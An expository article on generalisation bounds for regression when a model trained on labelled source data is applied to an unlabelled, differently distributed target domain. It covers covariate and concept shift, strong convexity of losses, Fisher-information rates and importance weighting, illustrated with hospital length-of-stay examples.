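# Generalisation bounds for regression when the target data differ from the source data and carry no labels

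## The problem: labelled source data, unlabelled target data

Domain adaptation is the problem of training a machine learning model on data from one setting, the source domain, and using it in another, the target domain, where the data follow a different distribution. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the analyst has inputs and outcomes from the source but only inputs from the target. The analyst therefore cannot measure a regression model's target error, which is how far its numerical predictions are from the true outcomes in the target domain. The best available substitute is an upper bound on that error, based on the source error, a measure of how much the two domains differ, and assumptions about what they have in common.

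Hospitals are a common example. One hospital trains a model to predict how long patients will stay, using their age, diagnosis and laboratory values. A second hospital wants to use the model from its first day, before any of its own patients have gone home, so it has no outcomes. Models tend to be less accurate at a new hospital. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* tested five forecasting models on intensive-care records, each time leaving one hospital out of the training data and testing on it. Over ten hospitals, the root mean squared error was 7.9% to 12.8% higher than on an ordinary test set, or roughly 16% to 27% higher in squared error, and the most accurate model lost the most accuracy. Developers often skip this kind of test. Only a third of the studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* tested their model on independent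 data.

### Setting and notation

Write P for the distribution of inputs in the source domain and Q for the distribution of inputs in the target domain. (Some papers, among them Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, use the two letters the other way round.) The analyst holds n labelled pairs (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n) whose inputs come from P, and a second sample of inputs from Q with no outcomes attached. The mean function is the expected outcome at a given input, E[Y | X = x]. It is f_s in the source and f_t in the target, and f_0 stands for both when they are equal. A predictor f then has two errors:

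source error = E_P[(f(X) − f_s(X))²]

target error = E_Q[(f(X) − f_t(X))²]

Both measure the distance to the mean function, not to the outcomes. Two patients with identical records may leave on different days, and no predictor based on those records can account for the difference. The risk is the expected squared distance from the prediction to the outcome, and it equals the error plus the variance of the outcomes around the mean function.

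*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) states its goal in terms of excess risk. This is a predictor's risk minus the smallest risk attained in the hypothesis class, the set of predictors the learner may choose from. Excess risk equals error if the class contains the mean function (a well-specified class). Otherwise (a misspecified class), it is smaller than the error, because it leaves out the distance between the mean function and the closest predictor in the class. A predictor can therefore have a small excess target risk and still predict poorly, if every predictor in the class is poor.

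### A two-region example

Suppose that patients at both hospitals fall into two regions of the input space. The common region holds 90% of source patients and 50% of target patients, and the rare region holds the remaining 10% and 50%. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and the two hospitals have the same mean function. The model's mean squared distance from that function is 0.01 in the common region and 0.04 in the rare one. Then

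source error = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.013

target error = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.025

The target error is nearly double the source error only because the mix of patients has changed. The model's error for each kind of patient is the same as before.

### The ordinary generalisation bound

Without any shift, learning theory has a standard answer to the question of how a model will do on new data. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give it in roughly this form. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every predictor f in the class satisfies

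source risk of f ≤ training error of f + 2 Rad_n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here the training error is the average loss on the sample, and Rad_n measures the complexity of the class. The last term allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.012. For many classes, the complexity term shrinks like 1/√n, as the last term does.

Rad_n is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Take the n inputs, toss a fair coin for each to get a sign σ_i of +1 or −1, and look for the function in the class whose values line up best with the signs. The complexity is the average of that best fit over coin tosses and samples:

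Rad_n(F) = E[ sup over f in F of |(1/n) Σ σ_i f(x_i)| ]

If a class can reproduce every pattern of signs, its complexity is 1 however large n is, and the bound is useless. Linear functions with coefficients of length at most W, on inputs of length at most r, have complexity at most Wr/√n. In the bound above, F is the class of losses that the predictors incur, so it depends on the outcomes too. The complexity of the predictors depends only on the inputs, so an analyst can also compute it on the target sample. Mansour and colleagues and Redko and colleagues use a factor of 2/n in the definition where Lee and Ma use 1/n, and this alone explains some of the differences between published constants.

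Every quantity in the ordinary bound is an average over P or over a sample from P. Changing the model's predictions only at inputs where P has no mass leaves both sides of the inequality unchanged, but can raise the target error as far as the loss allows. More source data does not help. For the fixed model in the two-region example, a larger source sample would estimate the figure of 0.013 more precisely, but the target error would still be 0.025.

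### Covariate shift and change of mean function

The two-region example is a case of covariate shift, in which the input distribution changes but the mean function stays the same. The second hospital might have more elderly patients, but an elderly patient with a given record has the same expected stay at either hospital. If the mean function changes, the same record leads to a different expected stay, perhaps because the second hospital has a rehabilitation ward next door and discharges people sooner. A change in the mean function is also called concept shift or posterior drift. The classical definition of covariate shift requires the whole distribution of outcomes at each input to be the same in both domains. Lee and Ma require only equal means, which is enough when error is measured as the distance to the mean function.

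In real transfers, the two kinds of shift occur together and are hard to tell apart. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a hospital readmission model that lost 6.1% in accuracy on average when researchers moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital. Using a diagnostic procedure, the researchers attributed significant losses in subgroups to both kinds of shift, with the number of emergency visits as the leading variable. After they corrected how they had extracted that variable from the records, the loss due to covariate shift was no longer significant, which showed that some of the apparent difference between the patients came from data processing.

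Two other hospital studies suggest that the mean functions differ between source and target, though neither is conclusive. In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, models usually performed worse when moved to another site, and reweighting the source patients to resemble the target patients helped little. Different mean functions would explain this, but reweighting can also fail because the weights are wrong or because too few source patients resemble the target patients.

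In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, length-of-stay models lost 15 to 20 points of performance when transferred in one direction between two hospital datasets and only 0.8 to 8.9 points in the other. The researchers interpreted the asymmetry as a sign that the hospitals determine length of stay differently. They may be right, but covariate shift alone can produce an asymmetry. In the two-region example, the same model's error falls from 0.025 to 0.013 when the shift is reversed, going from the even mix of patients to the 90–10 mix.

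### The three-term form

Most bounds for this problem limit the target error to a constant times the source error, plus a term for the shift in inputs and a term for the mismatch between the mean functions. A crude version has a two-step proof.

First split the difference f − f_t into (f − f_s) + (f_s − f_t). Because (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b²,

target error ≤ 2 E_Q[(f − f_s)²] + 2 E_Q[(f_s − f_t)²]

The first expectation is almost the source error, except that it averages over Q. Let M² be the largest value that (f − f_s)² can take, and let TV(P, Q) be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. Replacing Q by P then costs at most M² × TV(P, Q), so

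target error ≤ 2 × source error + 2M² × TV(P, Q) + 2 E_Q[(f_s − f_t)²]

Under covariate shift the last term is zero, the split is unnecessary, and the factors of 2 disappear. In the two-region example, TV(P, Q) is 0.4. If we knew that the squared distance never exceeds 0.04, the bound would be 0.013 + 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.029, close to the true value of 0.025. If we know only that outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1, we have to set M² = 1, and the bound is 0.413. The middle term makes the bound loose, so later bounds replace it with something smaller, for instance by weighting the source data or by using a discrepancy, a distance that counts only the differences the hypothesis class can detect.

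Redko and colleagues trace the first bound of this form to a 2007 paper by Ben-David and colleagues on binary classification, and Feng and Tian (2024) derive it line by line in *Lecture 2*. In the classification bound, the source error is multiplied by 1 because the loss that counts mistakes obeys the triangle inequality. The squared loss does not obey it, so the source error is multiplied by 2 in the regression bound.

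The analyst can estimate only part of the right-hand side. Source outcomes held back from training give the source risk, which is the source error plus the noise and is therefore a conservative substitute for the source error. The input-shift term needs only inputs, which are available from both domains, but not every distance can be estimated from them. Redko and colleagues point out that no finite sample suffices to estimate total variation for arbitrary distributions. The mismatch term needs target outcomes, which the analyst does not have. Two target domains with the same inputs but different mean functions would give the analyst identical data. This gap is widespread in the literature, and 16 of the 24 entries in the survey's summary table of learning bounds are marked as having a term that cannot be estimated.

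The mismatch term has a further difficulty, which Chen and Xia (2026) describe in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Suppose the target includes patients over ninety and the source has none. Then f_s is undetermined at those inputs, and the average of (f_s − f_t)² over Q can take almost any value, depending on how f_s is extended. Averaging over P has the same problem at inputs that the target lacks, where f_t is undetermined. Chen and Xia instead pair source inputs with target inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compare the outcomes within pairs. The result is well defined even without overlap. Their estimator still requires outcomes from both domains, so an analyst without target outcomes has to assume a limit on the mismatch.

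### Bounds for every predictor and bounds for one algorithm

The inequality above holds for any predictor, regardless of how it was chosen. Other bounds concern the predictor that a particular learning algorithm produces. Mansour and colleagues treat two questions separately. The first is how far a given predictor's target loss can be from its training loss on the source. The second is how far the predictor an algorithm learns from source data can be from the one it would have learned from target data.

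A bound that holds for every predictor also holds for the one an algorithm learns. Feng and Tian use this for classification with empirical risk minimisation, which picks the predictor with the smallest training error. Call the sum of the two shift terms Δ, and let h be the predictor in the class with the smallest target error. The learned predictor's target error exceeds its source error by at most Δ. Its source error exceeds that of h by at most a sampling term, and the source error of h exceeds its target error by at most Δ. So the learned predictor's target error exceeds that of h by at most 2Δ plus the sampling term. As n grows, the sampling term vanishes and the bound on this excess error tends to 2Δ.

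*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives a bound for the same method with similar terms: a distance between the domains, the gap between the smallest expected losses attainable in each, and a sampling error of order 1/√n. The gap again depends on target outcomes.

Sharper results exist for kernel ridge regression. A kernel K(x, x′) scores how similar two inputs are, and it generates a space of functions, a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, with a norm ‖f‖_H that is larger for rougher functions. Kernel ridge regression picks the function in this space that minimises

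(1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² + λ‖f‖_H²

where a large λ favours smooth functions and a small λ favours a close fit to the data. The solution is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, f(x) = Σ α_i K(x_i, x). The weights come from a single linear system, (K + nλI)α = y, in which K is the matrix of similarities between training inputs. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026) credits this method with nearly optimal rates under covariate shift, and describes the high-dimensional case with several sources as largely unexplored.

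For kernel ridge regression, Mansour and colleagues bound the difference between the source-trained and target-trained predictors at every input. The bound tightens as λ grows, but closer agreement does not imply greater accuracy. With a very large λ, both predictors are close to zero everywhere, so they agree whether or not zero is a sensible prediction.

*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) bounds the target error itself. It assumes covariate shift, a mean function that lies in the kernel's space, and a source that covers the target's inputs well enough. Under these assumptions, and with a suitable λ, its bound goes to zero as n grows, which the crude three-term bound cannot do while P and Q differ. In the two-region example, the fixed model's error in the rare region stays at 0.04, but an algorithm that retrains on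 more data can reduce it. About 1,000 of 10,000 source patients fall in the rare region, and their outcomes are evidence about the target too because the mean function is the same at both hospitals.

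## What strong convexity of the loss contributes

The three-term bound measures errors as squared distances, so it does not by itself limit the other losses that analysts use to train models. If a loss is strongly convex and smooth, it lies between two multiples of the squared distance, so a bound on either one gives a bound on the other, up to a constant factor. Neither property restricts how P and Q may differ, so another assumption is still needed to connect the two domains.

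### The two-sided inequality

Write ℓ(a, b) for the loss when the prediction is a and the correct value is b, and hold b fixed. The loss is m-strongly convex in a, for some m > 0, if for all a and c

ℓ(a, b) ≥ ℓ(c, b) + ℓ′(c, b)(a − c) + (m/2)(a − c)²

where ℓ′ is the slope in the first argument. In words, the loss rises above each of its tangents at least as fast as a parabola with curvature m. It is L-smooth if the same line holds with ≤ in place of ≥ and L in place of m. For a loss with a second derivative, the two conditions together mean that this derivative always lies between m and L.

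Now suppose that the loss is never negative and vanishes when a = b. Then b is a minimum and the slope there is zero, so setting c = b removes the first two terms on the right:

(m/2)(a − b)² ≤ ℓ(a, b) ≤ (L/2)(a − b)²

For the squared loss (a − b)², m and L both equal 2 and the two inequalities are equalities.

To see the use of this, take a case of covariate shift in which some argument shows that the target error is at most C times the source error. Then

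E_Q[ℓ(f, f_0)] ≤ (L/2) E_Q[(f − f_0)²] ≤ (L/2) C E_P[(f − f_0)²] ≤ (L/m) C E_P[ℓ(f, f_0)]

The first step uses smoothness in the target and the last uses strong convexity in the source. Together they introduce the factor L/m, and for some losses the target loss can exceed the source loss by this full factor. Suppose a hospital counts an underprediction of a patient's stay four times as heavily as an overprediction of the same size, with loss (a − b)² above the correct value and 4(a − b)² below it. Then m = 2, L = 8 and L/m = 4. A model that overpredicts by one day for every source patient and underpredicts by one day for every target patient has the same squared error in both domains, but its loss is four times as high in the target.

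Strong convexity is not always needed to move a bound from source to target. If no input is more than B times as likely under the target distribution Q as under the source distribution P, the target average of any non-negative loss, convex or not, is at most B times its source average. Strong convexity matters when the step from source to target works only for squared distances, as in arguments that use covariance matrices or kernel norms.

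### Repairing the triangle inequality

The three-term bound has factors of 2 because squared distance does not obey the triangle inequality, under which a route through an intermediate point is never shorter than the direct one. The squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but going through 1 gives only 1 + 1 = 2. The proof instead uses the weaker inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², which follows from (a − b)² ≥ 0 and is exact when a = b. With k terms in the sum, the factor is k. A loss that satisfies the two-sided inequality also obeys a weakened triangle inequality, with a factor of 2L/m instead of 2.

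Taking square roots avoids the factor of 2. The root of a mean squared distance does obey the triangle inequality:

√E_Q[(f − f_t)²] ≤ √E_Q[(f − f_s)²] + √E_Q[(f_s − f_t)²]

The root form is never worse than the doubled form, and is much better when one piece is much smaller than the other. For example, if the first piece is 0.025, as in the two-region example, and the mean functions differ by 0.01 at every input, the second piece is 0.0001. The doubled form then bounds the target error by 0.0502, while the root form gives (0.158 + 0.01)², or about 0.028. Authors often use the doubled form anyway, because its terms are averages and combine more easily with the rest of a proof.

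### Joint strong convexity is impossible

The derivation above needs curvature only in the prediction, with the correct value held fixed. *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2022) bounds the target loss of a model trained with a smoothness penalty, which grows when the model gives similar inputs different outputs. Its Assumption 2.3 requires a loss that is zero exactly when a = b and strongly convex in (a, b) jointly, which is more convexity than the derivation needs.

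A nonnegative loss that is zero whenever its two arguments are equal cannot be jointly strongly convex. Such a loss is zero at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), and its slope at (0, 0) is zero in every direction because that point is a minimum. The squared distance between the two points is 2, so joint strong convexity with constant m > 0 would require 0 ≥ (m/2) × 2 = m, which is impossible. Even ½(a − b)², the loss Mukherjee and colleagues use to sketch their proof, fails the assumption. Its matrix of second derivatives has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the zero is in the direction where a and b change by the same amount.

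The mistake matters little, because the proof can use the two-sided inequality alone. It would bound the target loss by L/2 times the squared distance, split that distance into three pieces, and use m to turn the source piece back into a loss. This gives a factor of 3L/m in the coefficient on the source loss. The corresponding factor in the published theorem is L(m + 3L)/(2m), which depends on the units of the loss. Doubling the loss doubles this factor, even though the ratio of target loss to source loss stays the same.

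### Which losses have curvature

Because outcomes are noisy, the derivation should for most losses use the expected loss, which averages the loss over the outcomes that can occur at a given input. Let b now be the minimiser of this expected loss. The excess over the minimum is never negative and is zero at b, so the derivation still holds. The table gives the curvature of the expected loss, with the lowest and highest values taken over the range between the prediction and b.

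| Loss | Lower constant m | Upper constant L | Condition for m > 0 and finite L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2 | 2 | None beyond finite variance |
| Logistic | p(1 − p) at the most extreme probability p | 1/4 | Predicted and true probabilities stay away from 0 and 1 |
| Absolute | Twice the lowest density of outcomes | Twice the highest density | Density near the median is neither zero nor infinite |
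| Quantile | Lowest density of outcomes | Highest density | The same, near the quantile |
| Huber, threshold k | Lowest chance of an outcome within k of the prediction | 1 | Some outcomes fall near the prediction |

Logistic loss is the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes such as readmission, and the model outputs the log-odds. The curvature of the loss is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, and it tends to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If the log-odds stay between −3 and 3, probabilities lie between about 5% and 95% and L/m is about 5.5. With limits of ±5, L/m is 38, and with ±10 it is about 5,500. Without a limit, m is zero and the lower inequality fails. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses such limits on the outputs to prove that the target risk has a single minimiser.

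Absolute loss consists of two straight lines that meet at a kink. It has no curvature, and near the kink no parabola with its vertex there lies above it. Noise in the outcomes can make the expected loss curved, however. When the prediction moves up slightly, the loss rises for every outcome below it and falls for every outcome above it, so the slope of the expected loss is the share of outcomes below minus the share above. The curvature is then twice the density of outcomes at the prediction. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, it is 0.80 at the median and 0.11 two units away, a ratio of 7.4. Absolute loss also obeys the triangle inequality as it stands, so an argument that only bounds one distance by a sum of others doesn't need curvature.

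Quantile loss is τ per unit of underprediction and 1 − τ per unit of overprediction, and its minimiser is the τ-quantile of the outcomes. A hospital that wants enough beds on nine days out of ten might use τ = 0.9. Feng, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*, cover this loss along with the squared, Huber and logistic losses. They replace curvature at every point with the assumption that, in both the source and the target, the expected excess loss of a predictor near the minimiser is at least a constant times its mean squared distance from the minimiser. They separately assume that the excess loss is at most a constant times that distance, but they need this only in the target. For quantile loss, this upper bound holds if the density of the noise is bounded.

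Without the upper inequality, Feng and colleagues can limit the excess target loss only through its slope, and their bound on this excess is of the order of the square root of their bound on the squared distance. A bound of 0.0001 on the squared distance would then guarantee an excess loss of at most order 0.01, rather than order 0.0001 with the upper inequality.

Huber loss is quadratic for residuals up to a threshold k and linear beyond it, which limits the influence of outliers. It has no curvature in the linear part, but the lower inequality can still hold there. For the version that equals ½(a − b)² near zero, the loss is at least 0.18(a − b)² as long as predictions stay within 5k of the correct value, so the inequality holds with m = 0.36. The proofs need this quadratic growth away from the minimum, and curvature at every point is only the most convenient way to get it.

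Changing the loss also changes which function the two domains must share. A few very long hospital stays make the mean length of stay longer than the median, and two hospitals can have equal means but different medians. A bound for absolute loss limits the distance to the median function, so Lee and Ma's weaker definition of covariate shift, which requires only equal means, is not enough for absolute or quantile loss. Minimising Huber loss recovers the mean function if the noise is symmetric, but not in general.

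### Curvature in predictions and curvature in parameters

Squared loss always has curvature 2 in the prediction. A training algorithm, however, chooses parameters, and the source risk can be almost flat in some of them. Take linear predictors f(x) = xᵀβ, and suppose that the true mean function is linear too, with coefficients β_0. Let Σ_P = E_P[xxᵀ] be the matrix of average products of the inputs in the source, and Σ_Q the same matrix in the target. Then

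source error = (β − β_0)ᵀ Σ_P (β − β_0)

target error = (β − β_0)ᵀ Σ_Q (β − β_0)

The source risk has curvature 2Σ_P in the parameters. If an input barely varies in the source, a large mistake in its coefficient barely raises the source error. The target error can be larger by a factor of up to

C = the largest eigenvalue of Σ_P^(−1/2) Σ_Q Σ_P^(−1/2)

and some β attains this factor, so no smaller constant works for all linear predictors.

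Suppose there are two inputs, with Σ_P = diag(1, 0.01) and Σ_Q = diag(1, 1), so C = 100. The second input has a typical size of 0.1 in the source and 1 in the target. A mistake of 0.3 in its coefficient adds 0.0009 to the source error and 0.09 to the target error.

The factor of 100 is a worst case over predictors. Least squares makes mistakes in both coefficients, and the average ratio is lower. Its estimate has covariance of about (σ²/n) Σ_P⁻¹, where σ² is the variance of the noise, so

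expected source error ≈ (σ²/n) Tr(Σ_P Σ_P⁻¹) = 2σ²/n

expected target error ≈ (σ²/n) Tr(Σ_Q Σ_P⁻¹) = 101σ²/n

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Least squares would need about 50 times as many source patients to be as accurate in the target as it is in the source. Still, both errors go to zero as n grows.

Could a different estimator avoid the loss of accuracy? Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, look for the estimator with the smallest worst-case target error when β_0 has length at most r, among all estimators that are linear in the outcomes. Unlabelled target inputs supply Σ_Q. Suppose that the two matrices have the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues s_i in the source and t_i in the target. The best linear estimator starts from least squares and multiplies the coefficient in direction i by 1 − λ/√t_i, or by zero if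 that is negative. Its worst-case target error is

(σ²/n) Σ (t_i/s_i) (1 − λ/√t_i)₊

where the plus sign replaces negative values by zero, and λ depends on r and shrinks to zero as r grows. For large r the formula returns the least-squares figure, 101σ²/n in the example.

Shrinking helps when data are scarce. With σ² = 1, r = 1 and n = 100, least squares has an expected target error of 1.01, slightly worse than the worst case for predicting zero everywhere. The best linear estimator reduces it to 0.50. At n = 10,000 the two errors are 0.0101 and 0.0100, so the advantage almost disappears. Lei and colleagues prove that nonlinear estimators cannot do much better if the matrices share eigenvectors or the target inputs vary in only one direction. In those cases, the error of their estimator is at most 1.25 times that of the best estimator of any kind.

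Ridge regression, the linear version of kernel ridge regression, shrinks most in directions where the source inputs vary little, whereas the estimator of Lei and colleagues shrinks most where the target inputs vary little. They construct a case with d inputs in which the worst-case error of ridge regression, even with the best penalty, is larger than that of their estimator by a factor of order d^(1/4). But they also show that ridge regression is optimal on average if the true coefficients come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The choice between them depends on whether the analyst wants protection against the least favourable coefficients or good performance on typical ones.

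With more coefficients than patients, the training error is flat in some directions, but the model can still predict well. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) proves that the excess target risk of ridge regression can fall at a rate of 1/n when the inputs have a few major directions and very many minor ones. The conditions include a limit on the target's total variance in the minor directions. In simulations with n² minor directions, the excess risk fell at this rate even for a model that fitted the training data exactly. Larger shifts in either group of directions raised the error.

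### Beyond linear models: Fisher information

The trace formula extends to other parametric models fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. For linear regression with Gaussian noise, this is least squares. The Fisher information is the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood in the parameters, and I_P and I_Q denote its values under the source and target inputs. In linear regression with unit noise variance, these are Σ_P and Σ_Q. In logistic regression, each input is weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of a positive outcome, so the Fisher information depends on both the loss's curvature in the prediction and the variation in the inputs.

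Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that maximum likelihood on the source data alone has an excess target risk of at most a constant times

Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹) log(d/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, once n passes a threshold. Here d is the number of parameters, and risk is the expected negative log-likelihood. They also prove a lower bound. For any estimator there are true parameters, within a small region, at which its expected excess risk is at least Tr(I_Q I_P⁻¹)/50n. This covers estimators that know both input distributions exactly, so unlabelled target inputs cannot improve the rate by more than a constant and the logarithm.

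The result does not require the density ratio ρ(x) = q(x)/p(x), how much more likely an input is under the target than under the source, to be bounded. For example, if ten inputs have independent standard normal distributions in the source and their joint mean shifts by a distance of 5 in the target, the trace rises from 10 to 35, so the guarantee weakens by a factor of 3.5. But the average of ρ² under the source is e²⁵, or about 70 billion, and a bound proportional to it would be worthless.

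The assumption that the model is well-specified makes this possible. A linear relationship learned in one region then holds everywhere, including where the source has almost no patients. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are large enough to make the assumption approximately true. But larger models make their other conditions harder to meet. The theorem requires the training objective to have a single local minimum, which is hard to guarantee for a neural network, and the threshold for n grows quickly with d. In their logistic example, with inputs shifted by a distance r, the threshold is proportional to d⁴(1 + r⁶). For d = 10 and r = 3, that is 7.3 million before constants and logarithms. They concede that the threshold may be far from tight.

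Lee and Ma obtain a similar-looking result for a doubly robust estimator, which uses preliminary estimates ρ̂ of the density ratio and f̂_0 of the mean function. It minimises

(1/n) Σ ρ̂(x_i) [(y_i − f(x_i))² − (f̂_0(x_i) − f(x_i))²] + (1/n_Q) Σ (f̂_0(x̃_j) − f(x̃_j))²

where x̃_1, x̃_2, … are the n_Q target inputs. The last sum uses f̂_0 as a stand-in for the missing target outcomes, and the first corrects it with real outcomes from the source. For well-specified parametric models, their bound on the target error is proportional to Tr(I_P I_Q⁻¹)/n + d/n_Q.

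This trace is the reverse of the one for maximum likelihood, so in the two-input example it is 1.01 instead of 101. The shift increases the constant in front rather than the trace. That constant contains the square of one plus the largest value of ρ̂. The second input's mean square is 100 times as large in the target, so the true density ratio must reach at least 100 somewhere, and with an accurate ρ̂ the constant is about 10,000 or more.

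An inaccurate ρ̂ could be much smaller, and Lee and Ma's claim that any preliminary estimates suffice cannot be right as stated. If ρ̂ and f̂_0 are both zero, the first sum vanishes and the second is the average of f² over the target inputs. The minimiser is then f = 0 whatever the outcomes are, and more data will not change that, even though the bound goes to zero. The fast rate needs a further condition to keep this bias small. Lee and Ma's more general bound accounts for the bias through a term proportional to the product of the errors in ρ̂ and f̂_0.

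All these parametric results change if the model is misspecified. Suppose the true mean function is x², source inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the analyst fits a straight line. With unlimited source data, least squares converges to 2x − 2/3, whose target error is 0.089. The best line for the target is 3x − 13/6, with an error of 0.006. The eigenvalue bound does not apply to the distance from the fitted line to f_0, because that difference is not linear. It would still apply to excess risk if one line were best in both domains, as *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) assumes, but here the best lines differ.

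Ge and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood converges to the wrong parameters in some misspecified cases where weighting each source example by the density ratio makes it converge to the right ones. Their guarantee for the weighted version requires a bounded density ratio. In well-specified models, this guarantee is never better than the one for unweighted maximum likelihood.

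## Reweighting the source data by the density ratio

Under covariate shift, a predictor's source error and target error differ only because some inputs are more common in one domain than in the other. The density ratio ρ(x) = q(x)/p(x) measures this difference at each input. Weighting source patients by ρ makes them represent target patients. This gives bounds on the target error and a way to train for the target.

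### The change of measure

For any function g of the inputs,

E_Q[g(X)] = ∫ g(x) q(x) dx = ∫ g(x) (q(x)/p(x)) p(x) dx = E_P[ρ(X) g(X)]

The middle step multiplies and divides by p(x), so p(x) must be positive wherever q(x) is. If the target includes patients over ninety and the source has none, no weighting of the source patients can represent them. Otherwise, setting g = (f − f_0)² gives an exact formula:

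target error = E_P[ρ(X) (f(X) − f_0(X))²]

In the two-region example, ρ is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 in the common region and 0.5/0.1 = 5 in the rare one. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.04 = 0.025, which is the target error.

Two bounds follow that need only a summary of ρ. Let B be its largest value. Replacing ρ by B in the formula gives

target error ≤ B × source error

Let V² = E_P[ρ²] be the second moment of ρ under the source. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root mean squares, so

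target error ≤ V × √E_P[(f − f_0)⁴]

In the example, B = 5 and the B bound is 0.065. V² is 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² = 2.78, so V is 1.67. If the squared distance is the same for all patients within a region, the V bound is 0.026, just above the true value of 0.025. The B bound is smaller than the total-variation bound, which was 0.413 for a loss limited to 1, and it requires no limit on the loss.

Neither new bound is always tighter. V² equals E_Q[ρ], the average of ρ over the target, so it is never larger than B. But the fourth power of the error makes the V bound sensitive to rare, large mistakes. Suppose a predictor's squared error is 1 for one source patient in a thousand and 0 for the rest. With the same B and V, the B bound is 0.005 and the V bound is 0.053. The B bound is exact if the predictor errs only where ρ equals B, and the V bound is exact if the squared error is proportional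 to ρ.

To apply the B bound, an analyst has to use the source risk in place of the source error, so B also multiplies the noise. In the example, a noise variance of 0.02 raises the bound from 0.065 to 0.165.

A predictor that uses only some of the inputs needs only the density ratio of those inputs. That ratio is an average of ρ over the omitted inputs, so it is at most B. In *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation*, Javidian (2026) proves the B bound for predictors restricted to the outcome's Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes the outcome independent of all the others. In one simulation, many of the inputs outside the blanket were proxies for the true causes, and their correlation with those causes changed sign in the target. A compressed linear model that used every input had a root mean squared error of 10.0 in the target, compared with 1.0 for one that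 used only the blanket. Covariate shift alone was enough to produce the larger error, because the expected outcome given all the inputs was the same in both domains.

Javidian also states that a predictor's excess risk is the same in the source and target domains. That is true in general only if the inputs in the blanket have the same distribution in both domains, as the paper's corollary implies. The two-region example, with errors of 0.013 and 0.025, is a counterexample.

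### Training on weighted data

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, used the change of measure to fit models. For squared loss, the analyst first obtains ρ from the inputs of both domains, then computes the weight ρ(x_i) of each source patient, and finally picks the predictor in the class that minimises

(1/n) Σ ρ(x_i) (y_i − f(x_i))²

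This method is called importance weighting. For a fixed f, the expected value of the weighted sum is the target error plus a noise term that does not depend on f. If the noise differs between the domains, as the weaker definition of covariate shift allows, the sum no longer estimates the target risk, but its expected value still has the same minimiser as the target risk.

In the straight-line example from the discussion of misspecified models, the target inputs cover only the upper half of the source's range. The density ratio is therefore 2 in that half and 0 below it, so the weighted fit ignores about half of the source patients. With unlimited data, the weighted fit is the best line for the target, and the target error falls from 0.089 to 0.006.

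The weighted fit discards half the patients, which matters when data are limited. If the noise variance is σ², estimating the line's two coefficients adds about 4σ²/n to the target error of the weighted fit and 2σ²/n to that of the unweighted fit. The weighted fit is better only when n exceeds roughly 24σ², which is 24 patients if σ² = 1 and 600 if σ² = 25. Shimodaira proves more generally that if the model is misspecified, the density ratio is the best choice of weights as n grows. For moderate samples, the best choice lies somewhere between the density ratio and equal weights, which are best if the model is correct.

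Equal weights are enough when the model is correct, that is, when the class contains f_0. At each input x, predicting f_0(x) minimises the expected squared distance to the outcome, so f_0 minimises the average loss under any set of positive weights. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, makes the same argument for maximum likelihood. The true parameters have the highest expected log-likelihood at every input, so they are the best parameters in both domains. Weighting a correct model therefore mostly adds variance, which agrees with the Fisher-information results of Ge and colleagues.

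An analyst whose model is rich enough to contain f_0 may still need the weights for model selection. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) point out in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that a very complex model has a large variance, so the analyst still has to choose how complex to make it. This is usually done by cross-validation, which holds out part of the data for testing. On source data, cross-validation estimates the source risk and may select the wrong model for the target. Weighting the held-out losses by ρ corrects this.

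### The cost in variance

A few heavily weighted patients can dominate a weighted average. If each outcome has noise variance σ², the weighted mean Σ ρ(x_i) y_i / Σ ρ(x_i) has a noise variance of

σ² Σ ρ(x_i)² / (Σ ρ(x_i))² ≈ σ² V² / n

because ρ averages 1 over the source and ρ² averages V². The weighted sample is about as informative as n/V² patients drawn from the target. In the two-region example, 10,000 source patients are worth about 3,600.

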